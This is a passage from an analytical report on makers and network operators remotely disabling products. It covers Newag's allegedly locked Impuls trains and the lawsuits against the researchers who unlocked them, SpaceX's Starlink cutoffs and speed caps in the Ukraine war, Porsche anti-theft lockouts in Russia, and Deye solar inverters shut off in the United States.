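In its white book, Newag denies that it ever introduced anything intended to cause breakdowns or to prevent competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, because servicing makes up about 5% of its business and it depends on a reputation for reliability to sell new trains. The company puts the reliability of the Impuls at 99%.

Newag's main complaint concerns licences. Newag says Koleje Dolnośląskie never bought one for the control software, so it had none to pass on to SPS, which never asked Newag for one. The maintenance manual is only one of six kinds of document that Polish rules require, and an overhaul at this level also requires the right software. Newag thinks bidders should have checked this first. It also accuses SPS of once fitting wheels and brake discs that did not match the trains' documentation, and says they were later replaced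 with the correct parts.

A missing licence does not explain why the trains stopped. They had been running without one since 2017, and trains 019 and 029 stopped before SPS had done anything to them. A missing licence also would not make a healthy compressor report a fault on a particular date. Newag may well be right, though, that the railway signed a poor contract.

In April 2024 Newag's spokesman told Woźniak that the company's source code contained no locking function. He also mentioned a "theory" that the hackers had changed the software without understanding it and made the trains "go crazy". This cannot explain the first failures, because SPS hired Dragon Sector because those trains had already stopped. In December 2023 Newag had also suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. A competitor would have had to write code that disabled trains while they were in its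 own workshop, install it on the trains of several railways, and then pay penalties when the trains stopped working.

The researchers' lawyer, Zbigniew Krüger, told Dziennik Gazeta Prawna that trains went to Newag with one version of the code and came back with another. He said anyone could check this by comparing copies of the code made just before and just after. He also said that the consultancy Deloitte had audited some of the copying, though Newag disputes that Deloitte oversaw it. If the copies are sound, they are the strongest available evidence of who changed the code, because Newag had the trains between the two copies.

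A warning message adds to the suspicion. According to q3k, Newag installed an update that made the cab display show a warning accusing the user of breaching copyright if the train was running when a lock should have stopped it. Newag cites this message in its white book as proof that the hackers knew they were breaking the law. Woźniak worked out that the message seems to have appeared when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days, the same limit as in the lock. The display and the control computer run separate programs, so somebody put the same number in both. Woźniak asked Newag what triggers the message, and the company replied that it did not know, "as we are not the authors".

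*We've not been trained for this* (Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz, 2024) reports that train operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. The speed is harder to explain than the price, because SPS had searched for months and Newag said that it knew nothing of any locks. The price alone proves little, since specialists often charge more for knowledge than for time. When asked what its technicians had done, Newag told Woźniak that they had restored "integrity" through diagnostics, verification and validation.

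Outsiders have mostly sided with the researchers. Woźniak reports that CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, judged their conclusions trustworthy. Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister, confirmed the findings, according to Rolling Stock World's *Newaggate*. A director of Koleje Mazowieckie told members of parliament that his company had 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains.

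The 5% figure only weakly supports Newag's argument about motive. iFixit estimates that servicing Impuls trains is worth about $40 million a year, and a company may want to increase even a small share of its business. Newag did have a great deal to lose from a scandal, and its shares lost a fifth of their value when the market opened after the story broke, according to Monitor, but that risk would deter a company only if it expected somebody to read the code.

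An idle timer could have an innocent purpose, such as forcing an inspection after a long standstill, but then the manual would probably mention it and the train would probably display an accurate message. Newag has not offered this explanation, and it would not account for the coordinates.

Newag's safety argument deserves more weight. Train control software has to meet a strict European standard, and passengers cannot judge whether three outsiders changed the right values. Newag wants any train that shows signs of interference withdrawn immediately until someone with a licence for the control software has checked it. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* finds no support for the claim that the unlocked trains are unsafe. The deputy head of Małopolska, where 26 Newag trains run, considered them safe, according to Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy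 Newag nie cichnie*. But he was speaking as a politician, and no independent engineering review of the unlocked trains seems to have appeared. Newag's proposal would also give the controlling party another way to deny use, because a holder who had bypassed a lock would need approval from Newag, or from someone Newag had licensed, before running the train again.

### The lawsuits and investigations

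In 2024 a Newag subsidiary that holds the company's software rights filed a lawsuit in Warsaw against SPS and the three researchers, alleging breach of copyright and unfair competition. A second suit, in Gdańsk, alleges unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. iFixit puts the claims at 6,453,000 and 5,100,000 zlotys, together more than $3 million. The Warsaw hearings began on 28 August 2024, when the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public.

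The copyright case depends partly on Top System, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it, or turn it back into something a programmer can read, in order to correct errors, including by switching off a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that Koleje Dolnośląskie was never a lawful holder of the software. It also argues that the researchers corrected nothing, and says in its suit that they installed no modified software. By Newag's reasoning, they changed a stored value, so there was no error or repair and no need to decompile anything.

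Woźniak replies that a mechanic may need to understand a whole engine to know which screw to tighten. The researchers could hardly have identified the right value without reading the code that used it. Newag's argument also undermines its earlier suggestions, because people who installed no modified software cannot have installed the locks. The point about lawful holding may be harder for the defendants to answer. If a railway can own a train for years without having any right to the program inside, the ruling protects very few owners of modern machinery.

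A lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civic organisation, told Woźniak that the case looked like a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to discourage public criticism. Newag had also asked Poland's Internal Security Agency to put everyone who attended the researchers' first talk under special surveillance.

The authorities have been slow to act. SPS complained to the competition office, UOKiK, in July 2022 and sent it a report that included the coordinates. Newag says UOKiK declined to open an antitrust case because it considered the matter a civil dispute arising from the railway's failure to secure access to the software. Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare* reported in December 2023 that UOKiK had started an investigation after the story became public. In March 2026, Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co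 robiła* described the investigation as explanatory proceedings, a preliminary stage at which UOKiK has not charged any company.

Newag also reported SPS to prosecutors in June 2022 over the train's recorder, and in 2023 it warned the Internal Security Agency and military counterintelligence about interference with train control systems. The agency passed the matter to prosecutors in Nowy Sącz that October.

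Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether somebody misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, according to a letter from the acting national prosecutor to the speaker of parliament (Bilewicz, 2024). That June, in TVN24's *Newag kontra hakerzy. Zarzucili spółce celowe wyłączanie pociągów, teraz dostali pozew*, the prosecutors' spokeswoman described the inquiry more specifically, as one into the installation of software that locks Impuls trains during normal operation. Her wording more or less presupposes that the software exists but leaves open who installed it.

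In *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau announced an audit, starting in March 2024, of West Pomerania's purchase of 17 trains from Newag. The audit concerns possible technical measures to limit competition in servicing. By the end of 2024, Kowalczyk and his colleagues had counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. None of the investigations seems to have led to a published finding by late 2026, and neither lawsuit seems to have reached a judgment.

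The rail regulator, UTK, has said the least in public. Newag wrote to it in March 2023 proposing that operators check the integrity of their control software and seal the service connectors. UTK asked for details. Newag says that nobody has acted on its proposals, and that UTK had repeatedly told railways to settle access to software in their purchase contracts. UTK does not seem to have announced any conclusion about the locks, although trains that report false faults would appear to be a safety regulator's responsibility.

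Three more trains locked in mid-2025, according to iFixit, and Newag at first refused to unlock them but later agreed. At least one Polish buyer now requires administrator access to everything down to the firmware so that it can repair its vehicles itself, according to a notice in TED (2026), the EU's journal of public tenders.

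## The Starlink terminals cut off in Ukraine

Russian soldiers' Starlink terminals stopped working in February 2026 because SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, cut off their service at the Ukrainian government's request. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, and a terminal is a portable dish that exchanges data with satellites passing overhead. The dishes were in good order but had no use without the service. Administrator access to the firmware, which at least one Polish buyer now demands for its vehicles, would not have helped the soldiers.

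This was an extreme form of failed authorisation check, because the network itself makes the check. A stolen harvester works once somebody unlocks it, and the Polish trains ran once Dragon Sector had changed a few stored values, but a soldier with complete control of a terminal's software would still need a satellite to connect to it. The only bypass is to make the network accept a forbidden terminal as a permitted one, and the network's owner controls the records of which terminals are permitted. *No connection* (2026), by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, describes a video in which soldiers used a terminal as a lunch table.

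### Smuggled terminals and guided drones

SpaceX does not sell Starlink or provide a connection in Russia. A terminal began to work as it approached the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). By 2024, evidence had emerged that Russian forces were importing terminals through third countries and activating them in the names of front people. The forces used the terminals to connect command posts, pass video from reconnaissance drones to artillery, and direct small infantry assault groups. Some units mounted transmitters on horses so that the connection moved with them.

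Russia had no comparable system of its own. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, writes that the army has spent decades and hundreds of billions of roubles on a digital command network that still does not fully work. Gonets, a Russian satellite system, is so slow that it can carry only short text messages.

Late in 2025, Russian developers started putting Starlink terminals on attack drones. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the US think tank Institute for the Study of War, traces the practice to the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 km. With a satellite link, operators could steer it in real time at trucks up to 100 km behind the front, and conventional jamming did little to stop it. The larger BM-35, with a reported range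 of up to 500 km, followed in mid-January 2026.

On 27 January drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. The Insider describes this attack as the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Russian Starlink terminals. But Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thought the drones had probably used a mesh network, in which they relay signals to one another, and mentioned Starlink only as a possibility.

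### From a speed limit to a whitelist

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, which was in force by 31 January. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* puts the threshold at roughly 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of Russia's fixed-wing strike drones. A terminal that stayed above 90 km/h for two minutes had to restart, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The limit applied to both armies' drones, so Ukraine also lost the use of the commercial service on drones flying above it. Stationary terminals, such as those in trenches, were unaffected.

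Ukraine used a whitelist, or list of approved devices, to cut off the Russian dishes in trenches. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that only registered and verified terminals would work in Ukraine and that SpaceX would disconnect the rest. Soldiers registered through Delta, the Ukrainian army's data-sharing system, and civilians through public service centres or the state's online portal. Kyiv could hardly have compiled a list of Russia's terminals, because their accounts were in other people's names, but it could ask its own users to identify theirs.

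The mass disconnection came on the night of 4 to 5 February. Pro-war Russian bloggers reported it late on the 4th, according to Charter 97's *Starlink Terminals Were Massively Disconnected From Russian Military In Ukraine* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* places the alarmed posts slightly later, after Musk had shared a registration guide shortly before 3 a.m. Some accounts date the cutoff to 1 February, when Musk said that SpaceX's measures seemed to have worked, but he was probably talking about the speed limit.

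Nobody has published an independent count of the terminals. Pruchnicka (2026), in *Starlink used by Russian forces deactivated on battlefield, Ukraine says*, reported that Ukrainian officials spoke of "thousands" and that Reuters could not determine the scale. The most specific number comes from InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group that used a fake registration service to get Russian soldiers to hand over their terminals' details. *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (BBC News, 2026) gives the group's total as 2,425, from Crimea to Gomel in Belarus. If the group's records are right, that is a minimum, since it leaves out terminals whose users did not submit their details.

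The pro-Moscow blogger Belorusskiy Silovik wrote that almost 90% of Russian units had no satellite internet. He had no reason to exaggerate in Ukraine's favour, but he did not explain how he knew. Valery Tishkov, the head of Russia's military communications, said that only individual units had ever used Starlink, "primarily to mislead the enemy". Other pro-war Russians dismissed his statement as stale public relations. RBC-Ukraine reports that SpaceX had blocked "most" Russian terminals by 5 February, which is a safer claim than saying it had blocked all of them.

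### Getting back onto the network

Kolomychenko quotes an investigator, Ruslan Leviev, who thought Russian soldiers might be able to change a terminal's serial number. This comes closest to bypassing the block on the device itself, but it would work only if the new number belonged to an approved terminal. The more common approach was to pay Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 cases where this had worked. Ukraine's office for prisoners of war said Russians were blackmailing prisoners' families into registering terminals too.

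Trying to restore service could be dangerous. Russian soldiers who answered the fake registration service gave away their positions, and Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the terminals near the front. The soldiers had also paid about $5,000 to register. InformNapalm passed on the details of about 30 Ukrainians who had been willing to register terminals in their own names, and Ukraine's security service warned that doing so was treason. Advanced Television's *Russia’s Starlink rival looks to 2027 access* (2026) reports that in August the security service announced it had broken up two more schemes to register terminals for Russian forces.

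### What the cutoff did at the front

Beskrestnov first said that all command of Russian troops had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Figures from Ukraine's General Staff do not show a collapse. It recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, but the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was the unusual day. The count also fell two days before the mass disconnection. These totals may hide a local decline, which a General Staff source described to Interfax-Ukraine, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026).

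The evidence on drones is better because drone operations needed the link most. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, had been publishing videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, but The Insider found none after the start of February. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that Rubikon stopped giving the locations of its strikes from 4 February. Ukrainian troops also said that the Molniya drones attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. In the south, Russia instead launched more glide bombs, which do not need Starlink.

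A Ukrainian drone operator told BBC News that the Russians had lost half their capacity for offence, but other soldiers had noticed little difference or thought that the weather and planned troop rotations might be responsible.

Ukraine then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, according to Euromaidan Press, which quotes the analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko attributing the advance to chaos caused by the shutdown. The Insider gives a similar figure, based on information from the Institute for the Study of War, but also a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres on part of the southern front. A spokesman for Ukraine's southern command denied that there had been a major counteroffensive. He said his forces had been clearing the "grey zone" between the armies, where a map can change a lot even when few positions change hands. By May the total had reached about 400 square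 kilometres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fakti.bg's *Satellite War* (2026).

On 10 February, the day before the reported advance began, Russia's internet censor also started slowing down Telegram, the messaging app that many units used to send coordinates, share drone video and organise air defence. The slowdown came too late to explain the disruption of 5 February, but it might have contributed to what followed. Its effect at the front is uncertain because the authorities agreed to postpone it in the war zone. It is also hard to separate from the effect of the Starlink cutoff, because a unit that had reached Telegram through Starlink lost both on the same night.

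Ukraine had also moved large contingents to the sectors where it advanced, so its troops there would probably have gained some ground without the cutoff. The cutoff very likely ended most satellite-guided Russian strikes for a time and slowed Russian command, and it gave Ukraine a good moment to attack. How many of the 201 square kilometres it accounts for is unknown. Reuters later described the cutoff as one of several factors that turned the war in Ukraine's favour that year, which seems about right, in a report carried by The Straits Times, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (2026).

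### What replaced the link

Russian units fell back on field telephones, fibre-optic cable, civilian Chinese radios and chains of wifi antennas. They could also use dishes for Gazprom's Yamal satellites, whose much higher orbit adds a delay. According to one complaint in The Insider, a soldier needs a code to aim the dish, and needs the internet to find the code. The dishes are also large enough that Ukrainian drones can use them to locate command posts. Kolomychenko expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems".

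Forecasts of how long Russia would need to adapt varied depending on what they covered. A former Ukrainian intelligence officer thought Ukraine had a couple of months to exploit the confusion. The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade thought Russia would spend about six months looking for an alternative to Starlink, and the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least six months to recreate even some of the lost strikes.

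Nine months after the cutoff, Russia had a partial replacement. It launched 32 satellites for its own network, Rassvet, in March and July, while Starlink has more than 10,000. In November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian forces were using the Rassvet satellites over Ukraine. Spider's Web's *Rosyjski Starlink już działa. Wiadomo, do czego go używają* (2026) reports that Rassvet provides good coverage at least twice a day, for more than an hour each time. That is enough for a planned drone strike but not for an infantry unit that may need help at any moment. The Ukrainian services have published no evidence linking a particular strike to Rassvet. Russia plans to have 292 satellites by the end of 2027, although TechRadar reports that it has been losing them faster than it can build them.

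A state with its own rocket industry therefore needed most of a year to restore a small part of the service that SpaceX had cut off overnight. By comparison, the first bypass on the Polish trains took about two months.

### Ukraine's own terminals went dark too

The whitelist also disconnected Ukrainians who had not registered. The Insider estimates that Ukraine has about 200,000 terminals, only half of which arrived through official channels. Donors and volunteers had bought many of the others for particular units. Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine* reports that failures may have been most common in the National Guard, the Territorial Defence and volunteer groups, because regular brigades had priority for government equipment.

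Getting back online took time. At first the list was updated only once a day, and civilians had to supply personal identification numbers. Some soldiers evidently feared that the army would confiscate any terminal it learned about. Beskrestnov promised them that no terminal would be taken away or assigned to another unit, and he apologised for the trouble.

Ukraine could fix most of this because it controlled the list and had people working on it. But a terminal bought for emergencies and stored in 2024 would also have lost its connection in February 2026, and an owner who switched it on during a blackout might have had no other way to get online and register.

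### The outages of 2022

In October 2022, long before Russian forces lost Starlink service, about 1,300 of the Ukrainian military's terminals went offline because of a lack of funding, CNN reported the following month. The military already had the dishes, but SpaceX was charging $2,500 a month to keep each one connected.

A more serious interruption seems to have come a few weeks earlier, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the order, that Musk had personally told staff to cut coverage there and that at least a hundred terminals had lost service. The Insider says he reportedly feared that too much Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear response. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate without saying which part was wrong, and referred to an earlier statement that the company was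 committed to serving Ukraine.

A similar dispute concerns a planned attack by Ukrainian naval drones on Russia's fleet near Crimea. The Insider writes that somebody turned the service off, while Pringle (2023) reports that Musk refused to grant access. The drones would have had no connection either way, but a careful planner can discover beforehand that coverage won't be extended, not that it will be withdrawn during an operation.

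### The speed caps of late 2026

By 2026 Ukraine was using Starshield to connect its faster drones. Starshield is a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces, which SpaceX provides to Ukraine under US government contracts. On the night of 13 to 14 October, Starshield links began dropping whenever a terminal moved faster than about 160 km/h. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry said there was no warning, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026). Stationary terminals worked much as before. The dropouts affected the mid-range strike drones that hit supply lines in occupied territory and the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

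Full speed returned on 24 October. Drone units have faced a speed limit again since about 10 November, and by late November it applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, according to two military sources in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. They said that some missions had very high drone losses and others were cancelled.

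It is unclear who ordered the October cap. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) and TechRadar collect the competing accounts:

| Who is speaking | Who decided, on this account |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | The US military and ultimately the president, who control Starshield |
| Sources of the Wall Street Journal | Musk himself |
| Three officials who spoke to Reuters | Somebody inside the White House |
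| Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | Not the White House; Musk decides on Starlink's speed and access |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | Not the Pentagon, which issued no directive |
| Donald Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |

The Journal's sources also disagreed about whether Musk had acted alone. Some officials said he had, while one person said he had first spoken to Trump and others, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine*. Raw Story's *Pentagon watchdog refuses to probe Musk’s Starlink slowdown* (2026) reports that senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate and that he declined.

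When the speed limit came back in November, SpaceX told Ukraine that it was imposing no restrictions and blamed a technical issue. Some evidence is consistent with a fault. Drone operators told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, that they could sometimes reach 125 mph (about 200 km/h) over occupied areas but at other times lost the link at low speed. But a fault would be unlikely to follow the front line, and in October the same terminals had stayed connected above 180 km/h in a neighbouring EU country, according to LB.ua's *Швидкість Starlink для окупованої території України залишається обмеженою* (2026). A deliberate setting based on location explains this much better, though the evidence does not show who chose it.

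The timing suggests a political motive. On 10 October Trump said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, "better damn well stop" attacking Russian oil refineries, and Musk added that Zelensky had gone too far. The cap followed four days later. It could not have stopped the refinery attacks directly, because Starshield does not work over Russia and Ukraine steers those drones by other means. If somebody intended the cap as pressure, it worked by hurting Ukraine elsewhere. Musk gives a different reason, that Kyiv broke the terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, but he also denies imposing the Starshield cap.

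Zelensky says that Russian drones are getting through to electrical substations because of the limit. This is plausible because an interceptor cannot catch a much faster jet without a working link. However, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) also reports that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August, and more of them would have reached their targets even without the limit. Pilots say the limit has gradually made their own attacks less efficient, so they use more drones for each target.

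Ukraine has few good alternatives to Starlink. Mobile phone networks are patchy and easier to jam, and mesh networks need expensive equipment and delay the video. The Israeli satellite provider HiSKY works even inside Russia, but its system needs specialists on hand during missions. Switching is also slow. Manufacturers have set up many of the drones for SpaceX's services and often need them back to fit another system, so Ukraine cannot simply connect thousands of finished drones in storage to a different network.

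One manufacturer has instead designed a drone to fly below the speed limit. On 1 December Ptashka Drones presented a satellite-guided attack drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, about 20 km/h under the limit, so it will stay connected unless the limit drops below that speed.

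## Porsche cars in Russia and Deye solar inverters in the United States

Unlike a Starlink terminal, a car can work without an outside signal. But in late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped running, apparently because their anti-theft units had lost their outside signal. A year earlier, home solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working in the United States after failing a check on whether Deye permitted their use there.

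In both cases, the equipment was in working order and had everything it needed on site, and people still disagree about whether anyone intended it to stop. The evidence suggests that nobody decided to stop the Porsches. Someone at Deye, however, must have decided that inverters in the wrong country should not run, even if a program carried out the shutdowns.

### How an anti-theft unit stopped the cars

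Porsche drivers in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities complained of engines cutting out and of blocked fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Rolf, Russia's largest car dealership group, received a surge of calls on 28 November. Some engines stalled immediately after starting (Red Hot Cyber, *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization*, 2025), and others stopped mid-journey (Stahie, *Porsche Cars Have Begun Dying in Russia*, 2025). The figure of "hundreds" comes from owners and dealers, and nobody seems to have published a count.

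The unit responsible is Porsche's Vehicle Tracking System (VTS). CarExpert dates it to 2013, and it is now in its fourth generation. VTS uses satellites to track the car's position so that the car can be traced if it is stolen. It works like a satnav rather than like Starlink, although press reports called it satellite-linked. iDNES.cz's *Náhle přestanou jezdit. Porsche a BMW v Rusku mají problém* reports that the cars also contain an eSIM, a built-in card for the mobile phone network, and that losing the right connection can trigger the lock.

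According to Thubron's *Hundreds of Porsches across Russia stopped working after unexplained satellite outage*, the system responds to a lost connection as it would to an attempted theft, by locking the engine and cutting off the fuel. Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* gives the same explanation. The design makes sense because a thief with a jammer could defeat a tracker that did nothing when it lost reception, but the unit cannot distinguish a thief's jammer from an army's.

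Loss of signal alone probably does not explain the engine locks, since it would also strand Porsche drivers in underground car parks. Some further condition must trigger the lock, such as a very long outage, signs of active jamming, or an implausible position reading. Porsche does not seem to have published the exact rule, which makes it harder to say what went wrong in Russia.

### Fault, jamming or a deliberate act

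A Rolf representative told the Russian news site RBC that "it's possible this was done deliberately", but offered no evidence. The suspicion was understandable because Porsche had stopped deliveries and suspended its business in Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Thubron reports that only cars in Russia failed. But jamming, or a fault in a Russian phone network, would also have disabled only cars in Russia.

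Porsche denied involvement in the failures, according to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*. Sabotage could also have hurt Porsche itself, because it still owns three Russian subsidiaries that it has been unable to sell. The failures don't seem to fit the pattern of sabotage either, because they occurred over many weeks and a reboot revived some of the cars, whereas SpaceX cut off most Russian terminals in one night.

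Old parts do not usually fail by the hundred in the same week, so something outside the cars probably changed. A fault in an ageing part would be a more ordinary explanation, and a weakness in older hardware may have played a part if newer cars were unaffected. In January, iDNES.cz reported that the trouble could occur in any Porsche built from 2013 to 2019 and mainly affected Macans and Cayennes from 2016 to 2018. But Thubron includes every Porsche built after 2013 with the unit, and Rolf said at first that all models and engine types were affected.

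By January, mechanics were blaming the Porsche failures on Russia's defences against Ukrainian drones. Russia jams satellite navigation to throw drones off course, and it also shuts down mobile networks over large areas. RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) describes the shutdowns but does not mention cars. A tracker that uses both kinds of signal is likely to have trouble under these conditions. BMWs with the ConnectedDrive system reportedly had similar problems, which would suggest that the cause was not specific to Porsche. However, Prokopec, in *Už se ví, proč Rusům náhle ve velkém přestávají fungovat jejich Porsche*, found no confirmation that the BMW problem was widespread.

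Interference is either jamming, which drowns out the real signal, or spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. A spoofed receiver appears to work normally but reports the wrong place or time. Poland's government site gov.pl describes spoofing as more insidious than jamming and increasingly common. A parked car with a spoofed receiver could appear to be crossing the city with its engine off, as it would if a thief were towing it.

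The cheapest repair fits spoofing better than jamming. Prokopec, relying on the Russian Telegram channel Mash, reports that independent workshops were fitting a metal cover over the unit. A cover blocks genuine signals as well as false ones, so if losing the signal alone had locked the engines, it should have made the problem worse, but the cars ran. This inference rests only on a Telegram channel's report of what workshops were doing, and Prokopec notes that precise information about which signal was being jammed is missing.

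The interference explanation also has a weakness, because interference had been spreading across Europe since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Polish page, and Porsches outside Russia kept running. The most likely cause is that interference in Russian cities became strong enough to set off a sensitive trigger in the cars' tracking units. Russian Life's *Traffic-Jammed* (2026) mentions an investigation, but no official result seems to have followed.

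### How owners got their cars back

Getting the cars working again took hours to days. Some members of the Russian Porsche Macan Club switched off or rebooted the VTS. Others disconnected the car's battery for up to ten hours, which may have been needed to drain a small backup battery in the unit. Some dealers partly dismantled cars to reach the unit. An owner in St Petersburg whose car would not start said he spent two days trying to find out what had happened.

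Within weeks, workshops had set prices for the work. The metal cover cost 8,000 roubles, about $100. Disconnecting the anti-theft system cost 20,000 to 30,000 roubles, according to iDNES.cz, and reprogramming the engine's control computer so that the lock no longer affected it cost up to 150,000, nearly $2,000. One Macan driver paid 28,000 roubles for reprogramming, with no guarantee that the fault would not return, and another 32,000 for the tow. By then the failures had become more frequent and there were queues.

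Even so, this was far quicker than the two months it took to fix the first Polish train. The lock depended on a separate box that a mechanic could reach, and any workshop could copy a method that had worked elsewhere. Owners managed without Porsche, which had confirmed the problem but offered no official solution, according to Prokopec. Most of these bypasses left the car without its theft protection.

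### A household's reserve of electricity

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that household appliances use. A hybrid inverter also manages a battery, charging it when the panels produce more than the house needs and drawing on it when they produce less.

If the grid fails, the inverter switches the house to the battery. pv magazine's *Deye releases new off-grid inverter series* (2026) reports that Deye's latest models do this within 4 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 20 for conventional ones, which keeps computers from restarting and motors from faltering. The battery gives a household a small reserve of power, perhaps enough to run a fridge and some lights overnight. A house without a grid connection depends on the system every day. All the power passes through the inverter, so if it stops, the house has no electricity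 even when the battery is full and the sun is shining.

### The notice on the inverter's screen

On 15 November 2024, Deye inverters in the United States and some other places stopped working and displayed a notice. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, from a German IT blog, describes a photograph of the notice, which said that the inverter was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom and gave a contact for each country.

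The American contact was Sol-Ark, which sells inverters under its own brand with hardware and software from Deye. According to the blog, which drew on an article by the solar site solarboi.com, Sol-Ark had held the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States since 2018 and had gone to court over imports that bypassed it. Such imports are known as grey-market goods, meaning genuine products sold outside the maker's authorised channel. On an electricians' forum, solarken passed on reports from owners who believed they had bought Sol-Ark's own product from an American distributor (*Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*).

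Deye told the German news site heise online that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. It said its inverters regularly check their own authorisation and display the notice automatically if the check fails. Deye said the purpose was safety, because inverters without certification from UL, a US product-testing organisation, may not be sold in the country and could be dangerous to use.

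According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Sol-Ark replied that it had done nothing wrong and had no control over Deye's actions. It complained that the notice wrongly suggested it could service these inverters.

Two rivals, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which develop inverters together for the American market, gave a different account. They said that homeowners' systems had stopped working and that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Both had an obvious interest in embarrassing a competitor, but the photographed notice gives their account some support because it directed American owners to the company with the sales rights.

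### Was it automatic?

Deye may be right that nobody manually triggered the shutdown on 15 November, but it was not an accident, because somebody had written the software check and decided in which countries inverters would fail it.

The timing also suggests a more recent decision. These inverters had been running, so they must have been passing the check or had not yet received it. Inverters without an internet connection kept working, according to both the German blog and the Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-rights site. A check that ran entirely inside the machine, with a date in its code, would have stopped those too. The others must therefore have received something over the internet, such as new firmware, a revised list of serial numbers, or a refusal from Deye's server. A person would have had to prepare any of these.

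Three unnamed people told Reuters that the inverters had been "disabled from China", according to a May 2025 article reprinted in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025). Their account and Deye's denial could both fit the same event if a server in China refused the authorisation.

Deye's safety argument has some merit. An inverter that keeps feeding a power line after the grid has failed can electrocute workers repairing the line, and certification is meant to prevent that. But this danger does not arise in a house with no grid connection, and an uncertified inverter was no more dangerous in November than in October. Cutting off a household's electricity without warning is also hazardous. Safety and sales rights could both have been reasons for the shutdown, since a single location check enforces both.

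Nobody has established how many inverters stopped. Reuters could not determine the number or any effect on the grid, and the US Department of Energy declined to comment. The only estimate from anyone who could know is Deye's "a few". Deye's claim that the problem was confined to the United States looks doubtful, because the German blog cites reports from Canada and Panama, as well as the US territory of Puerto Rico. The blog's headline goes too far in listing Britain and Pakistan, because the notice shows only that Deye's rule covered those countries, not that any inverter stopped there.

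No Sol-Ark-branded inverter seems to have stopped working. Sol-Ark says it manages and updates its products through its own platform. The blog added a correction from solarboi.com's writer, who saw no sign that Deye could shut down Sol-Ark inverters.

### Sixteen days without power

Deye advised owners to contact their seller or Deye itself for approval, but also said it could not support the inverters because it did not sell in the United States. The warranty from Deye (2025) still excludes hybrid inverters sold and installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and Mexico.

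Sol-Ark offered households an equivalent inverter at a reduced price until 31 December 2024. This helped somewhat, but households that accepted had to pay for a second inverter, from the company whose exclusive rights their first purchase had infringed.

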